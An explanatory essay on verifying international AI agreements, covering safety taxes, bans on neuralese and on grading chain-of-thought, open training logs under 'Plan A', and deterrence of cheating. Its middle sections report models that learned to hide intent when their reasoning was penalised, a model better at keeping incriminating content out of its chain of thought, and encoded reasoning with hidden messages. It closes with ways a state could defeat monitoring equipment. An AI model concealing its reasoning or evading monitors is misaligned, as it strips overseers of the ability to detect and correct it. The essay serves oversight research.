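# Verifying international AI agreements on safety taxes and banned training practices, and how open training logs change the incentive to cheat

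## Background: training runs, agreements and the problem of trust

Verifying an international AI agreement means gathering evidence about whether states and companies follow the rules they have accepted for building AI, rather than taking their word for it. The rules might require developers to accept a safety tax, which is the extra compute, time or lost capability that comes with using a safer method. They might also ban certain ways of training or designing AI. Either kind of rule burdens the party that follows it, which gives an advantage to a rival who cheats. Most of the relevant work also happens inside data centres that outsiders cannot see into.

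As of December 2026, no such agreement is in force. Researchers have proposed several ways to verify compliance with one. The most open proposal would make nearly all records of frontier AI research (work on the most capable models) public so that anyone could search them for breaches.

### How developers make a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. A training run is a job on many chips that produces or changes those weights. The chips pass text or other data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce it. Engineers plot this error, known as the loss, on a curve that falls during the run, and they save intermediate copies of the model, called checkpoints. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a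 grader scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the weights again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Before a full-sized training run, researchers carry out many smaller experiments to learn which design, data mix or training method is worth the expense. Afterwards, the developer runs the finished model to get answers from it, which is called inference. Inference does not change the weights, but it can use the same chips as training. Reinforcement learning also includes a great deal of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before a grader can score them. A building full of busy chips might therefore be training a new model or serving customers, and the two look much alike from the outside.

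Some arithmetic shows why large runs need so many chips. A common rule of thumb puts the compute of a training run, its total processing work, at about six operations for every weight and every token of data (a token is a word or a piece of one):

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. Take a model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data. These are round figures for illustration and describe no particular company's model. The run needs about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. A chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in practice, would take some 9,500 years. A thousand such chips would take nine and a half years, and 40,000 of them about three months. A developer who wants the model before it is obsolete has to gather tens of thousands of chips and wire them together.

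This is why monitoring usually focuses on compute. Code and ideas are easy to hide, but chips are physical goods with few makers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog essay on the proposal examined below, notes that a handful of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei design AI chips, a handful of factories such as those of TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China can produce them, and most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. The essay also says that this approach has a limit, because chips and algorithms improve every year, and once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

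An inspector can count a party's chips to learn how much computing it could do, but needs run logs to see what it ran. A run log records a job's code, data, chips, time, owner and results, including its loss curve. An agreement's coverage is the share of the world's relevant chips whose logs are open to checking.

### Why rivals who prefer caution may still race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a predicament for AI companies in the summer of 2026, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down together, but a lab or country that slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. The phrase "prisoner's dilemma" covers two situations in which verification must do different things, and it helps to put numbers on them.

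Suppose two developers each choose between caution and racing. Each scores 4 if both are cautious and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 3, because it wins but has to live with a hastily built system, while the cautious one loses the lead and scores 0. Mutual caution is the best outcome for both. But if $p$ is the probability that the rival is cautious, caution scores $4p$ on average and racing scores $3p + 2(1-p)$, so caution is the better choice only when $p$ is above two thirds. If each developer puts that probability at one half, both will race. Good evidence of restraint is enough to make both choose caution, since each was racing only because it doubted the other.

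If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing beats caution whatever the rival does, which makes the game a strict prisoner's dilemma. Proof that the rival is being cautious does not remove the temptation to race. Caution can last only if each side expects the other to notice a breach and respond, so that the cheater's advantage is short-lived. Verification therefore has to reassure each side about the other and also lead a would-be cheater to expect detection and a response.

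It is not obvious which set of numbers fits. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters in July that he thought pacing AI as it grows more capable was in everyone's interest, which suggests the milder game. Axios also reports a fear among US labs and policymakers that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead, and a government that believes being first would bring a decisive advantage is playing the harsher game. A scheme for states that distrust each other has to work in the harsher game. People who work on such schemes call this requirement "trustless", meaning that the deal should be worth having even for a party that expects the other to cheat as hard as it can.

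The same pressure affects particular research choices. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a policy paper by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the example of "neuralese", reasoning that a model does in internal numbers people cannot read. Current models do much of their reasoning in written text, and many researchers would regret losing the chance to monitor it. But each company has a reason to investigate designs that would make this reasoning harder to read, because a competitor might do so first. Companies that would rather avoid such designs would benefit from a ban, provided each could see that the others were obeying it.

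### Good rules, kept rules and broken rules

Arguments about AI agreements often run together three questions that have separate answers.

Even perfect verification would not show whether the rules are any good. A ban could be pointless or block useful work. In an August 2026 report on proposals to "pace" AI development, the US think tank IFP found the term vague enough to cover many different policies. It asked which research activities pacing should apply to and where the freed-up resources should go.

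Verification checks whether the parties to an agreement keep its rules. It also discourages cheating, because a party that expects others to find its secret training run has less reason to start one.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI Futures Project's plan contains no procedure for settling disagreements short of destroying the other side's computing capacity. This objection is serious even if every breach is detected, because a threat too drastic to carry out may deter nobody. It also matters for verification, because a government would want stronger evidence before an attack than it would need for a diplomatic complaint.

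### The state of play in December 2026

The closest thing to an international arrangement is a limited one between China and the United States. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, as Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refer to exchanging views on risks and benefits but contain no limit on development and no right of inspection. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, is domestic and voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes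 it as a formal version of industry self-regulation.

Employees of frontier AI companies have pressed for something firmer. Their open letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures in early August. The signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible, but the commentator Zvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for an immediate one.

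In November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signatories, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. He still rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and his earlier plan combined coordination with China and continued export controls. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. All three would give the government power to block dangerous models, but none has become law.

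On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails. One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

The technical groundwork for verification has begun but is unfinished. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, distinguishes approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and cautions that the mechanisms "vary in maturity". The hardware exists at small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's own pilot on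 a single rack of Nvidia chips and a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring equipment. Such equipment might one day support claims such as "these chips are only doing inference" and "this training run follows the agreed code and data". A single rack is far smaller than a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, and in August IFP was still recommending that somebody build a first fully verifiable data centre. Astral Codex Ten puts the necessary technology one to two years away. Amodo sells into this field and the blog's author helped write Plan A, so both accounts of progress come from people who want the approach to succeed.

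### Plan A and its claim about open logs

The proposal to publish the logs comes from "AI 2040: Plan A", published on 9 July 2026 by the AI Futures Project. The group is best known for "AI 2027", a scenario in which a race to build AI smarter than humans ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is also a year-by-year story, but Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say it shows what they think should happen, rather than what will. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, move their chips into data centres that each side can audit, and raise the permitted level of AI capability in step. Superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when it would have come without the deal. They chose the story form because they think most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to write out in detail how they would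 succeed. Writing the story is a fair test of whether the plan is coherent, but it provides no evidence that verification would work in practice.

The plan centres on total research transparency, the proposal to publish nearly all frontier AI code, experiments and run logs while keeping model weights secret. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Total research transparency would be nice*, gives the rule of thumb that everyone can see anything an AI researcher can see. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues for this mainly on the grounds that it would improve decisions by governments and companies. It presents its claim about cheating as a further benefit, in a single paragraph.

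According to the paper, making training logs public makes defection, or breaking the agreement for advantage, "massively more difficult". A company or country might want to misuse monitored chips, either for a massive illegal training run or for a run that it could defend as legal but that strains the rules. If only official auditors (people with special access to check compliance) read the logs, the cheater has to outwit a small and overstretched group. If the logs are public, rival companies, academics and anyone else without an official inspection role can read them too, which brings far more brainpower to the search. The cheater also cannot predict what analyses those people will run, and so cannot prepare a disguise against all of them. This argument is based on incentives, and the paper gives no figure for the improvement.

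That conclusion holds only if five things are true. The first three would matter just as much if only auditors read the logs, and the other two arise because the logs are published.

1. The logs cover all the chips that matter. Public scrutiny cannot reach a covert project, AI development on chips hidden from the agreement's monitors. The AI Futures Project estimates that the parties could trace 98.5% of existing chips, but in *Additional research for Plan A* its authors admit to "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

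2. The logs are true. If a party can run one job and record another, or leave a job out, a million readers will study a fiction.

3. A competent reader of an accurate log can recognise a breach. Forbidden training may resemble an ordinary experiment, and where the rule itself is vague, experts could look at the same run and disagree about whether it broke anything.

4. Outside analysts add to the chance of recognition. They have to find things that the auditors would have missed, which depends on their skill, their access and their reasons for looking, as well as their number.

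5. Openness does not make cheating more rewarding. The authors accept that publication would let more algorithms leak to covert projects, so the policy that exposes a cheat on monitored chips could also help one who works on hidden chips.

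## Safety taxes and banned practices as rules that can be checked

Nobody can find a breach in a run log, however accurate, until the parties have agreed on what counts as one. An agreement on a safety tax is usually also a ban, which makes it harder to verify, because a party can show that it used extra compute far more easily than it can show that it never used a banned practice.

### What a safety tax measures

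Suppose two methods can produce a model of the same capability, and the safer one needs more compute. The safety tax at that capability is

$$T = \frac{C_{\text{safe}}}{C_{\text{cheap}}} - 1$$

where $C_{\text{safe}}$ is the compute that the safer method needs and $C_{\text{cheap}}$ is what the cheapest method needs. If the cheapest method takes $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ operations and the safer one takes $1.5 \times 10^{27}$, the tax is 50%.

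The formula also shows how much a developer gains by cheating. With a budget of $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations, a developer that secretly uses the method that needs less compute gets 1.5 times as much out of them as an honest developer with the same budget, or can build the same model in two thirds of the time. In general, the cheater gains a factor of $1 + T$, so a higher tax strengthens the temptation to cheat.

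The tax varies with the size of the model. A safer method might need 10% more compute for a small model and 200% more for a large one. The tax can also change while the rule stays the same. If someone finds a way to reduce the compute needed by the most efficient method to $0.75 \times 10^{27}$ operations, the tax in the example rises from 50% to 100%, although the honest developer uses the same amount of compute as before. A run log can show how much compute a developer used, but not how much the most efficient method would have needed. If the parties have stopped working on that method, they may have only a rough idea of that amount.

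The term "safety tax" comes from "alignment tax". By 2020, alignment researchers such as Paul Christiano were using the older term to mean whatever a developer gives up by building an AI system that does what people intend instead of the system that is easiest to build. OpenAI researchers later used it more narrowly, to mean the benchmark performance their models lost when trained to follow instructions.

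A safety tax comes from a restriction on how a developer makes its model, not from a charge, as the word "tax" might suggest. Three other policies would leave the same developer, with its $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations, free to choose its method. A levy would charge it for its chips or its computing. A compute cap of $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ operations would stop it at that figure. A duty to spend a fifth of its compute on safety research would take $0.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations out of its budget, but it could still use the rest to train its model by the most dangerous method available.

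An agreement would impose a safety tax by banning the less safe method that needs less compute, so that any developer who still wanted the same capability would have to use more. Simply ordering developers to use 50% more compute would not work, because they could comply by running chips to no purpose. The agreement would also have to allow the extra compute. If the banned method needed $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ operations and the agreement capped each run at that level, an honest developer could not reach the agreed capability, so the cap would have to rise to $1.5 \times 10^{27}$. Under Plan A, the parties ban the less safe algorithm and make up the difference with more chips, which is one reason the plan calls for countries to go on building data centres during a slowdown.

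But the extra allowance is risky because a cheater can use it too. Once every party may use $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations on a run, only the ban on the method that needs less compute keeps any of them from exceeding the agreed capability.

### Showing payment and showing absence

To show that it complied with the safety tax on a particular model, a developer opens one training run to an auditor, sharing the code, the data, the number of chips and the running time. The auditor checks that the code implements the safer method and that the chip-hours add up to the right amount of compute. The developer can keep all its other projects private.

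A ban is a claim about every run. If $R$ is the set of all the runs that a party has carried out, the two claims look like this:

- Payment: there is a run in $R$ that used the safer method and produced this model.
- Ban: no run in $R$ used the forbidden method.

A developer can show that it met a safety tax with one example. Showing that it complied with a ban is harder, because opening 9,999 of its 10,000 training runs leaves one that could have broken the rule. Even if it opens all 10,000, the auditor needs a reason to believe that there were no others. Proving a breach is easier than proving compliance, since a single forbidden run is enough.

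Because the safety tax depends on a ban, evidence that a developer complied with the tax is also weaker than it seems. The developer could open the logs of a run that fully complied while using the banned method to train a second model in another building.

A size threshold makes secret training runs easier to rule out. A party with 500,000 chips, each sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, can perform about $6.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations in a year, enough for at most six runs of $1.0 \times 10^{27}$. An auditor who can account for the chips' time does not have to search for secret runs of that size, because the chips had no time left to perform them. This reasoning works only for banned practices that use a lot of compute, and some of the practices that worry safety researchers use very little.

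### Four rules and their log entries

The definitions are easier to judge against particular rules. The table sets out four that an agreement might contain.

| Rule | What a breach is | Log entry that would show it | Where the wording is vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neuralese | A model carries its reasoning from step to step in numbers that people cannot read | The code for the model's design, and how often it repeats each block of layers | How much unwritten computation counts as reasoning |
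| No training pressure on written reasoning | A training signal depends on the text of the model's reasoning | The exact input to every grader | Pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly |
| No run above a compute limit | A run uses more operations than the limit | Chips, running time, and the checkpoint that the run started from | Where one run ends and another begins |
| No use of a listed algorithm | A run carries out a method on the list | Source code and settings | When a variant is still the same algorithm |

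The compute limit takes the least judgement to check. At the rate given above, $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about 290 days. An auditor can multiply the number of chips by the running time and by that rate, then compare the result with the $6ND$ estimate from the size of the model and its data.

The parties would disagree about which compute belongs to a training run. Suppose a developer trains a model with $0.6 \times 10^{27}$ operations, saves a checkpoint, and starts a "new" run from it with another $0.6 \times 10^{27}$. Each run is under the limit, but the finished model has had $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ operations of training. The rule therefore has to count all the compute behind a set of weights, and the log has to identify the checkpoint at which each run began. The parties would also have to decide whether to count the compute another model used to write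 the training data, and the inference that produces a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. If they left out that inference, a large part of the compute in some runs would not count toward the limit.

Parties might ban an algorithm such as "Prefix Sliding", which Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, describes as a new way to make models cheaper to run. The model keeps its initial instructions and the last several thousand tokens of its reasoning, and discards many of the tokens in between. Someone reading the code could look for the part that discards them. But one developer might delete the tokens from the model's working memory and save them in a file for human monitors, which would break the rule but do little harm. Another might compress the tokens into numbers that people can't read, which would do the same harm as discarding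 them without using a banned algorithm. Developers can write around a rule that defines the algorithm by its code, but to define it by its effect, the parties have to agree on how to measure that effect.

### The neuralese rule and the case of Astra

A reasoning model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers, so it solves hard problems by writing down intermediate results and reading them back in. Researchers call this text its chain of thought. *What is neuralese?* explains that with full neuralese, the model would pass itself a long stream of numbers instead of text, because numbers could carry more information than words.

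Researchers from several rival companies have said that they want models to keep reasoning in readable text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta with academics and government researchers, describes readable reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. In the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluation group METR published in May 2026, four companies said that they did not use neuralese architectures. This is a useful record of what the companies were willing to say, but verification is supposed to replace this kind of assurance. Within four months, a dispute over a new model had shown how much such a claim depends on the definition of neuralese.

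In early September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming model would make less of its thinking visible. The technique is "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. Each token passes once through a stack of layers in an ordinary model, but Kahn explains that a looped model sends it through the same block of layers several times, feeding the block's output straight back in without producing any text between passes.

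Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, defines depth as how far a model can think in one step before it has to write something down. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and could not get far in one step, so a model with at most twice its depth should still have to do much of its reasoning in text.

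The machine-learning writer Raschka doubted that the loop was the right thing to worry about. Reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, but so do ordinary layers, and a larger model would have a similar effect. A block of 25 layers used four times per token is as deep as a stack of 100 layers used once.

If a ban on neuralese had been in force, then, informed people would have disagreed about whether Astra broke it. The answer depends on which of several rules the parties had written:

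- A ban on loops would be easy to check in the code. It would forbid a shallow model with a loop and permit a much deeper one without.
- A limit on depth is closer to the purpose, and a log could contain the number. But *What is neuralese?* points out that outsiders had no direct evidence for Pachocki's figure, and that depth may be a setting that the developer can change. An auditor would have to check it in the deployed model as well as in the training run.
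- A limit on lost monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning) would address the purpose directly. Nobody could read it off a log, though, because it requires tests on the finished model and agreement about which tests to use.

OpenAI has already adopted a loose version of the last rule. According to Gizmodo, the company promises in Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but the card does not define the limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard and said that it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. He was right, and Plan A also needs such specifications.

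A well-drafted ban might still fail to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, attributed the decline to the models' growing intelligence rather than to changes in architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives a more mixed account. It reports that some architectural changes did improve a model's ability to reason without writing, as did lower perplexity, which means better text prediction. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence from several sources that supports the finding on perplexity.

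Large models are ordinarily trained to predict text better, and no ban on neuralese would restrict that. All parties could obey such a ban in every run and still find after a few years that their models' written reasoning had become much less informative.

Reasoning written in text can also become misleading. Schulz (2025) separates neuralese from "encoded reasoning", in which the model still writes words but readers cannot recover the real reasoning from them. This can happen if the language drifts away from normal usage, if the model hides messages in innocent-looking sentences, or if it reasons in a way too alien for people to follow. OpenAI reported no evidence of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning. Parties that care about readability would therefore want to test it regularly, alongside any ban on particular designs.

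### What readable reasoning costs

The available figures on looped models suggest the tax could be large. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched the performance of standard models with 50% to 90% less computing power. If a looped model needs half the compute, the tax is $1/0.5 - 1$, or 100%. If it needs a tenth, the tax is $1/0.1 - 1$, or 900%, and a cheater could get ten times as much from the same chips.

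Those percentages come from research on looped models in general, and OpenAI says it limited its use of the technique in Astra, so they should not be taken as the safety tax of forbidding what OpenAI did. Kahn also describes the saving mainly as one on each prompt. Much of the tax would therefore fall on inference, and a company with many customers would need the extra compute every day, long after training ended. An agreement would have to say whether its allowance of extra compute covered both training and inference.

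The safety tax of forgoing full neuralese may be close to zero at present because, according to *What is neuralese?*, nobody has yet demonstrated its theoretical benefits. If so, a ban would be easiest to accept now, before any company has a working method to give up.

A proper estimate would compare the compute used by a more readable model and a less readable one of equal capability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* provides part of what this comparison needs. It introduced tests of monitorability and studied how the results changed with reinforcement learning, pretraining, and the compute a model uses while answering.

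### Training pressure on written reasoning

A developer can also make readable reasoning unreliable without changing the model's design. If the grader in reinforcement learning sees the reasoning as well as the answer, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when models were penalised for "bad thoughts" about exploiting loopholes, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent.

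The obvious rule is that no training signal may depend on the text of a model's reasoning. A reader can check this by looking at what the developer's software sent to the grader. If that included the reasoning, the grader could have used it.

Two leading companies that had reasons to avoid this practice have done it by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also trained a still earlier model, Opus 4, this way, apparently because the company had not made clear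 whether it wanted to avoid the practice.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a check of 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the 8% error, provided that the person checking knew what to look for. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a share $q$ of episodes breaks the rule and an auditor inspects $n$ of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one breach is

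$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 8% and $n$ at 100, the chance is above 99.9%. With $q$ at 0.01%, it is about 1%, and the auditor would need about 30,000 samples to raise it to 95%. More samples can make a large breach very unlikely, but they never show that $q$ is zero. Redwood Research also suggests an automated test that would suit an auditor with enough access. The test changes only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and checks whether the score changes.

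OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought after building a system to search its past training runs for such cases. In one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of attempts. The company investigated, concluded that the damage to monitorability was probably slight, and showed a draft to outside reviewers. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. The review says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern its author had about deploying the models because of the accident.

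If the model mentioned a desire for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, the model might have learned to stop mentioning it without OpenAI's tests detecting the change. Whether such weak pressure matters depends on how much reinforcement learning the model went through, and OpenAI withheld that figure as commercially sensitive. The reviewer added that the evidence would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed the company was reporting selectively. Rival states would have to make that assumption about each other. A run log that included the amount of reinforcement learning would supply the missing figure, which is a practical reason for an agreement to require one.

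The rule's boundary is also unclear. Grading only a model's answers can change how it reasons, because habits it learns in its answers spread to its reasoning. A new model trained on an older model's outputs may also pick up misleading reasoning from them. According to the review, both effects plausibly matter more than the accidental grading did. But a rule against all indirect pressure would forbid most modern training.

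A rule that forbade any reward based on reasoning would ban a safety method along with harmful training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. In tests on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, this stage improved monitorability in every case. The parties could make an exception for methods they had approved in advance, but each exception would give a cheater another way to pass off forbidden work as permitted.

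### When the breach is an accident

Anthropic and OpenAI would both have broken a strict version of the written-reasoning rule in several models without knowing it. Such accidents make a breach weaker evidence of cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one party in ten is cheating, and that an inspection would find such a breach in 90% of cheaters and 30% of honest parties. Of every 100 parties, 9 cheaters and 27 honest ones would then show a breach, so a party found in breach would have only a 25% chance of being a cheater. If better checks reduced the accident rate among honest parties to 3%, that chance would rise to 77%.

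Careful engineering therefore strengthens the evidence against real cheaters, and it need not take much work. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic had many teams building training tasks in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Accidents may still become more common as companies leave more of the work to AI systems that could overlook such errors.

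If an agreement excused every accident, cheaters could claim that their violations were accidents, since a log records what a grader received but not why someone sent it. Punishing every accident as defection would be worse, because few companies would keep looking for accidents if they were penalized for each one they found. The public knows about these cases because the companies looked for them and reported what they found.

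A better rule would require steps that a party can control and an inspector can check. The party would have to scan every run for the fault, report it within a fixed time, and keep the affected model out of more sensitive uses until outsiders have tested it. The fault would count as an accident if the party had done all this, but skipping the scan or failing to report the result on time would be a breach regardless of intent.

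## When cheating pays: detection, proof and response

A government or company tempted to break an agreement will weigh what it could gain against what it would lose if the others found out. A simple formula shows how likely detection has to be before cheating stops being worthwhile. Even good monitoring can fail to deter cheating if the parties cannot prove what their monitors found or will not act on it.

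### The basic calculation

Let $G$ be what a party gains if it cheats and nobody notices, $L$ what it loses if the others catch it, and $d$ the probability that they do. On average, cheating is then worth

$$(1-d)G - dL$$

This is below zero, and a party that cares only about its own advantage will keep the rules, when

$$d > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If the gain is 100 and the loss is 400, the threshold is 100/500, or 20%. Inspectors could miss almost four breaches in five and cheating would still lose on average. If the gain were 1,600 and the loss stayed the same, inspectors would have to catch more than four in five.

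The $d$ in the formula is the cheater's own estimate of the chance of detection. If an intelligence service has a secret method that detects nine breaches in ten, it will catch cheats, but it will not deter a rival who believes the chance of detection is one in twenty.

The formula treats every detection as leading to a penalty. In practice, an accuser may know about a breach from a source it cannot reveal, or from evidence that does not convince anyone else. If the accuser can prove only a share $s$ of the breaches it detects, and a cheater keeps its gain whenever proof is lacking, the condition becomes

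$$d > \frac{1}{s} \cdot \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If half of detected violations can be proved, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 20% to 40%. If fewer than one in five could be proved, even certain detection would not be enough.

A cheater may also keep its gain after others have detected and proved the breach. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010), a cryptography paper, compares this to letting a captured bank robber keep the stolen money. Cheating is then worth $G - dL$, and the threshold rises to $G/L$, or 25% in the example. A developer that has trained a forbidden model and hidden a copy of its weights can keep its gain in this way, because closing its data centre does not take the model away. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, no probability of detection will deter such a developer.

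### Why early detection matters

The longer a breach goes unnoticed, the more of its gain the cheater can keep. A party with much more capable AI than its rivals may also be harder to punish. Suppose that inspectors who catch the breach in the first month can take away the whole gain of 100 and impose the full loss of 400. Cheating is then deterred if the chance of detection is above 20%. If they catch it in the tenth month, the cheater keeps the gain and the other parties dare to impose a loss of only 150, so the chance of detection would have to be above about 67%.

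How soon inspectors must detect cheating depends on how fast the cheater can train. In the previous section's example, a run of $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ operations took 100,000 chips about 290 days. Inspectors who found it after a month would stop it with about a tenth of the training done. Ten million chips could finish the same run in about three days, so detection after a month would come too late.

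Under Plan A, countries keep building data centres during the slowdown, so the second case becomes more realistic each year. Its critics and authors both call the accumulated chips "dry tinder", because they would make AI development very fast if the deal broke down. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that detection within several days could be too slow. By then an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, might be over, or far enough along for the defector to copy out its weights and algorithms before it lost its data centres. Nobody knows whether AI progress could be that fast, but as chips accumulate, a detection time that suits the agreement in its first year may be far too long by its tenth.

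### Cheating out of fear

A party with no wish to get ahead might still cheat because it expects others to. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a rival will secretly break the rules, and would lose 300 if that happened while it kept them. Successful cheating then brings the usual 100 and avoids an expected loss of 150, so $G$ is effectively 250. The threshold rises from 20% to 250/650, or about 38%.

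If good monitoring convinced this party that the chance of a rival cheating was only one in ten, its effective gain from cheating would be 130 and the threshold about 25%. A rumour of a secret project, even a false one, has the opposite effect and can make cheating attractive to parties that had no interest in it before.

The AI Futures Project argues that large-scale cheating would not be worth attempting under Plan A. A covert project would have to stay undetected and also progress fast enough to win, and the group puts the chance of both at under 10% in its scenario. But whether cheating is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. If a project has a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of punishment, the expected benefit is positive if the gain is more than nine times the loss. If some failed projects go undetected, so that the chance of punishment is only 50%, a gain of more than five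 times the loss is enough. A government that expected the first superintelligence to settle the balance of power permanently might well think the gain was that large.

A reader of the group's blog raised a different objection, that China could gain by signing and cheating even if its covert project failed, because the agreement would have slowed America down. This gives China a reason to sign in bad faith rather than refuse to sign, but a weaker reason to cheat afterward, since it would get the same American slowdown by complying and wouldn't risk ending it.

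### Opponents who want to stay hidden

Aumann and Lindell developed their account of cheating for secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust each other compute something from their private data, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing the losing bids. Designers of such systems had usually assumed one of two kinds of opponent. A "semi-honest" participant follows the procedure but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives, whereas a "malicious" one will do anything. Protection against malicious participants was possible but often too slow to use.

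Aumann and Lindell proposed a third, the covert adversary, which will cheat in any way it can but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many companies, politicians and diplomats, who cannot be presumed honest but would suffer from exposure. Their systems guarantee that honest parties will detect any attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor, which designers can set to suit the stakes.

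In this method, one party prepares several encrypted copies of the computation. The other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check that they are correct, then uses the remaining copy. If one of ten copies is rigged, the cheat works only if that copy is the one left unopened. Together with a similar safeguard for the inputs, three copies give a deterrence factor of one half, and ten give about nine tenths. A comparable system built to withstand malicious opponents needed at least 680 copies, although researchers conjectured that 160 might be enough.

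Lower deterrence factors can require even less work. *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) describes a way to catch cheats with a probability of one quarter for about twice the work of an unprotected system, plus an overhead that depends only on the number of inputs. One quarter would be enough in the example with a 20% threshold. These figures are for cryptographic calculations, and the work of inspecting data centres may depend on quite different factors, but there too a small part of the checking may provide most of the deterrence.

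*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that describes a monitoring system for rival states, applies the covert adversary model to AI agreements. A state that wants to seem compliant has to stay hidden every time it tries to defeat the monitoring equipment, whereas an attacker who did not mind exposure could try as often as it liked. If each attempt carried a 5% risk of discovery, a project that needed fifty attempts would have a 92% chance of being discovered.

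That figure assumes the risks are independent, and a careful cheater would try to make sure they were not. The draft notes that a state could build a replica of the monitoring system and practise on it in secret until it had a reliable method, after which fifty attempts would be little riskier than one. The draft proposes several layers of monitoring, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them at once on every attempt.

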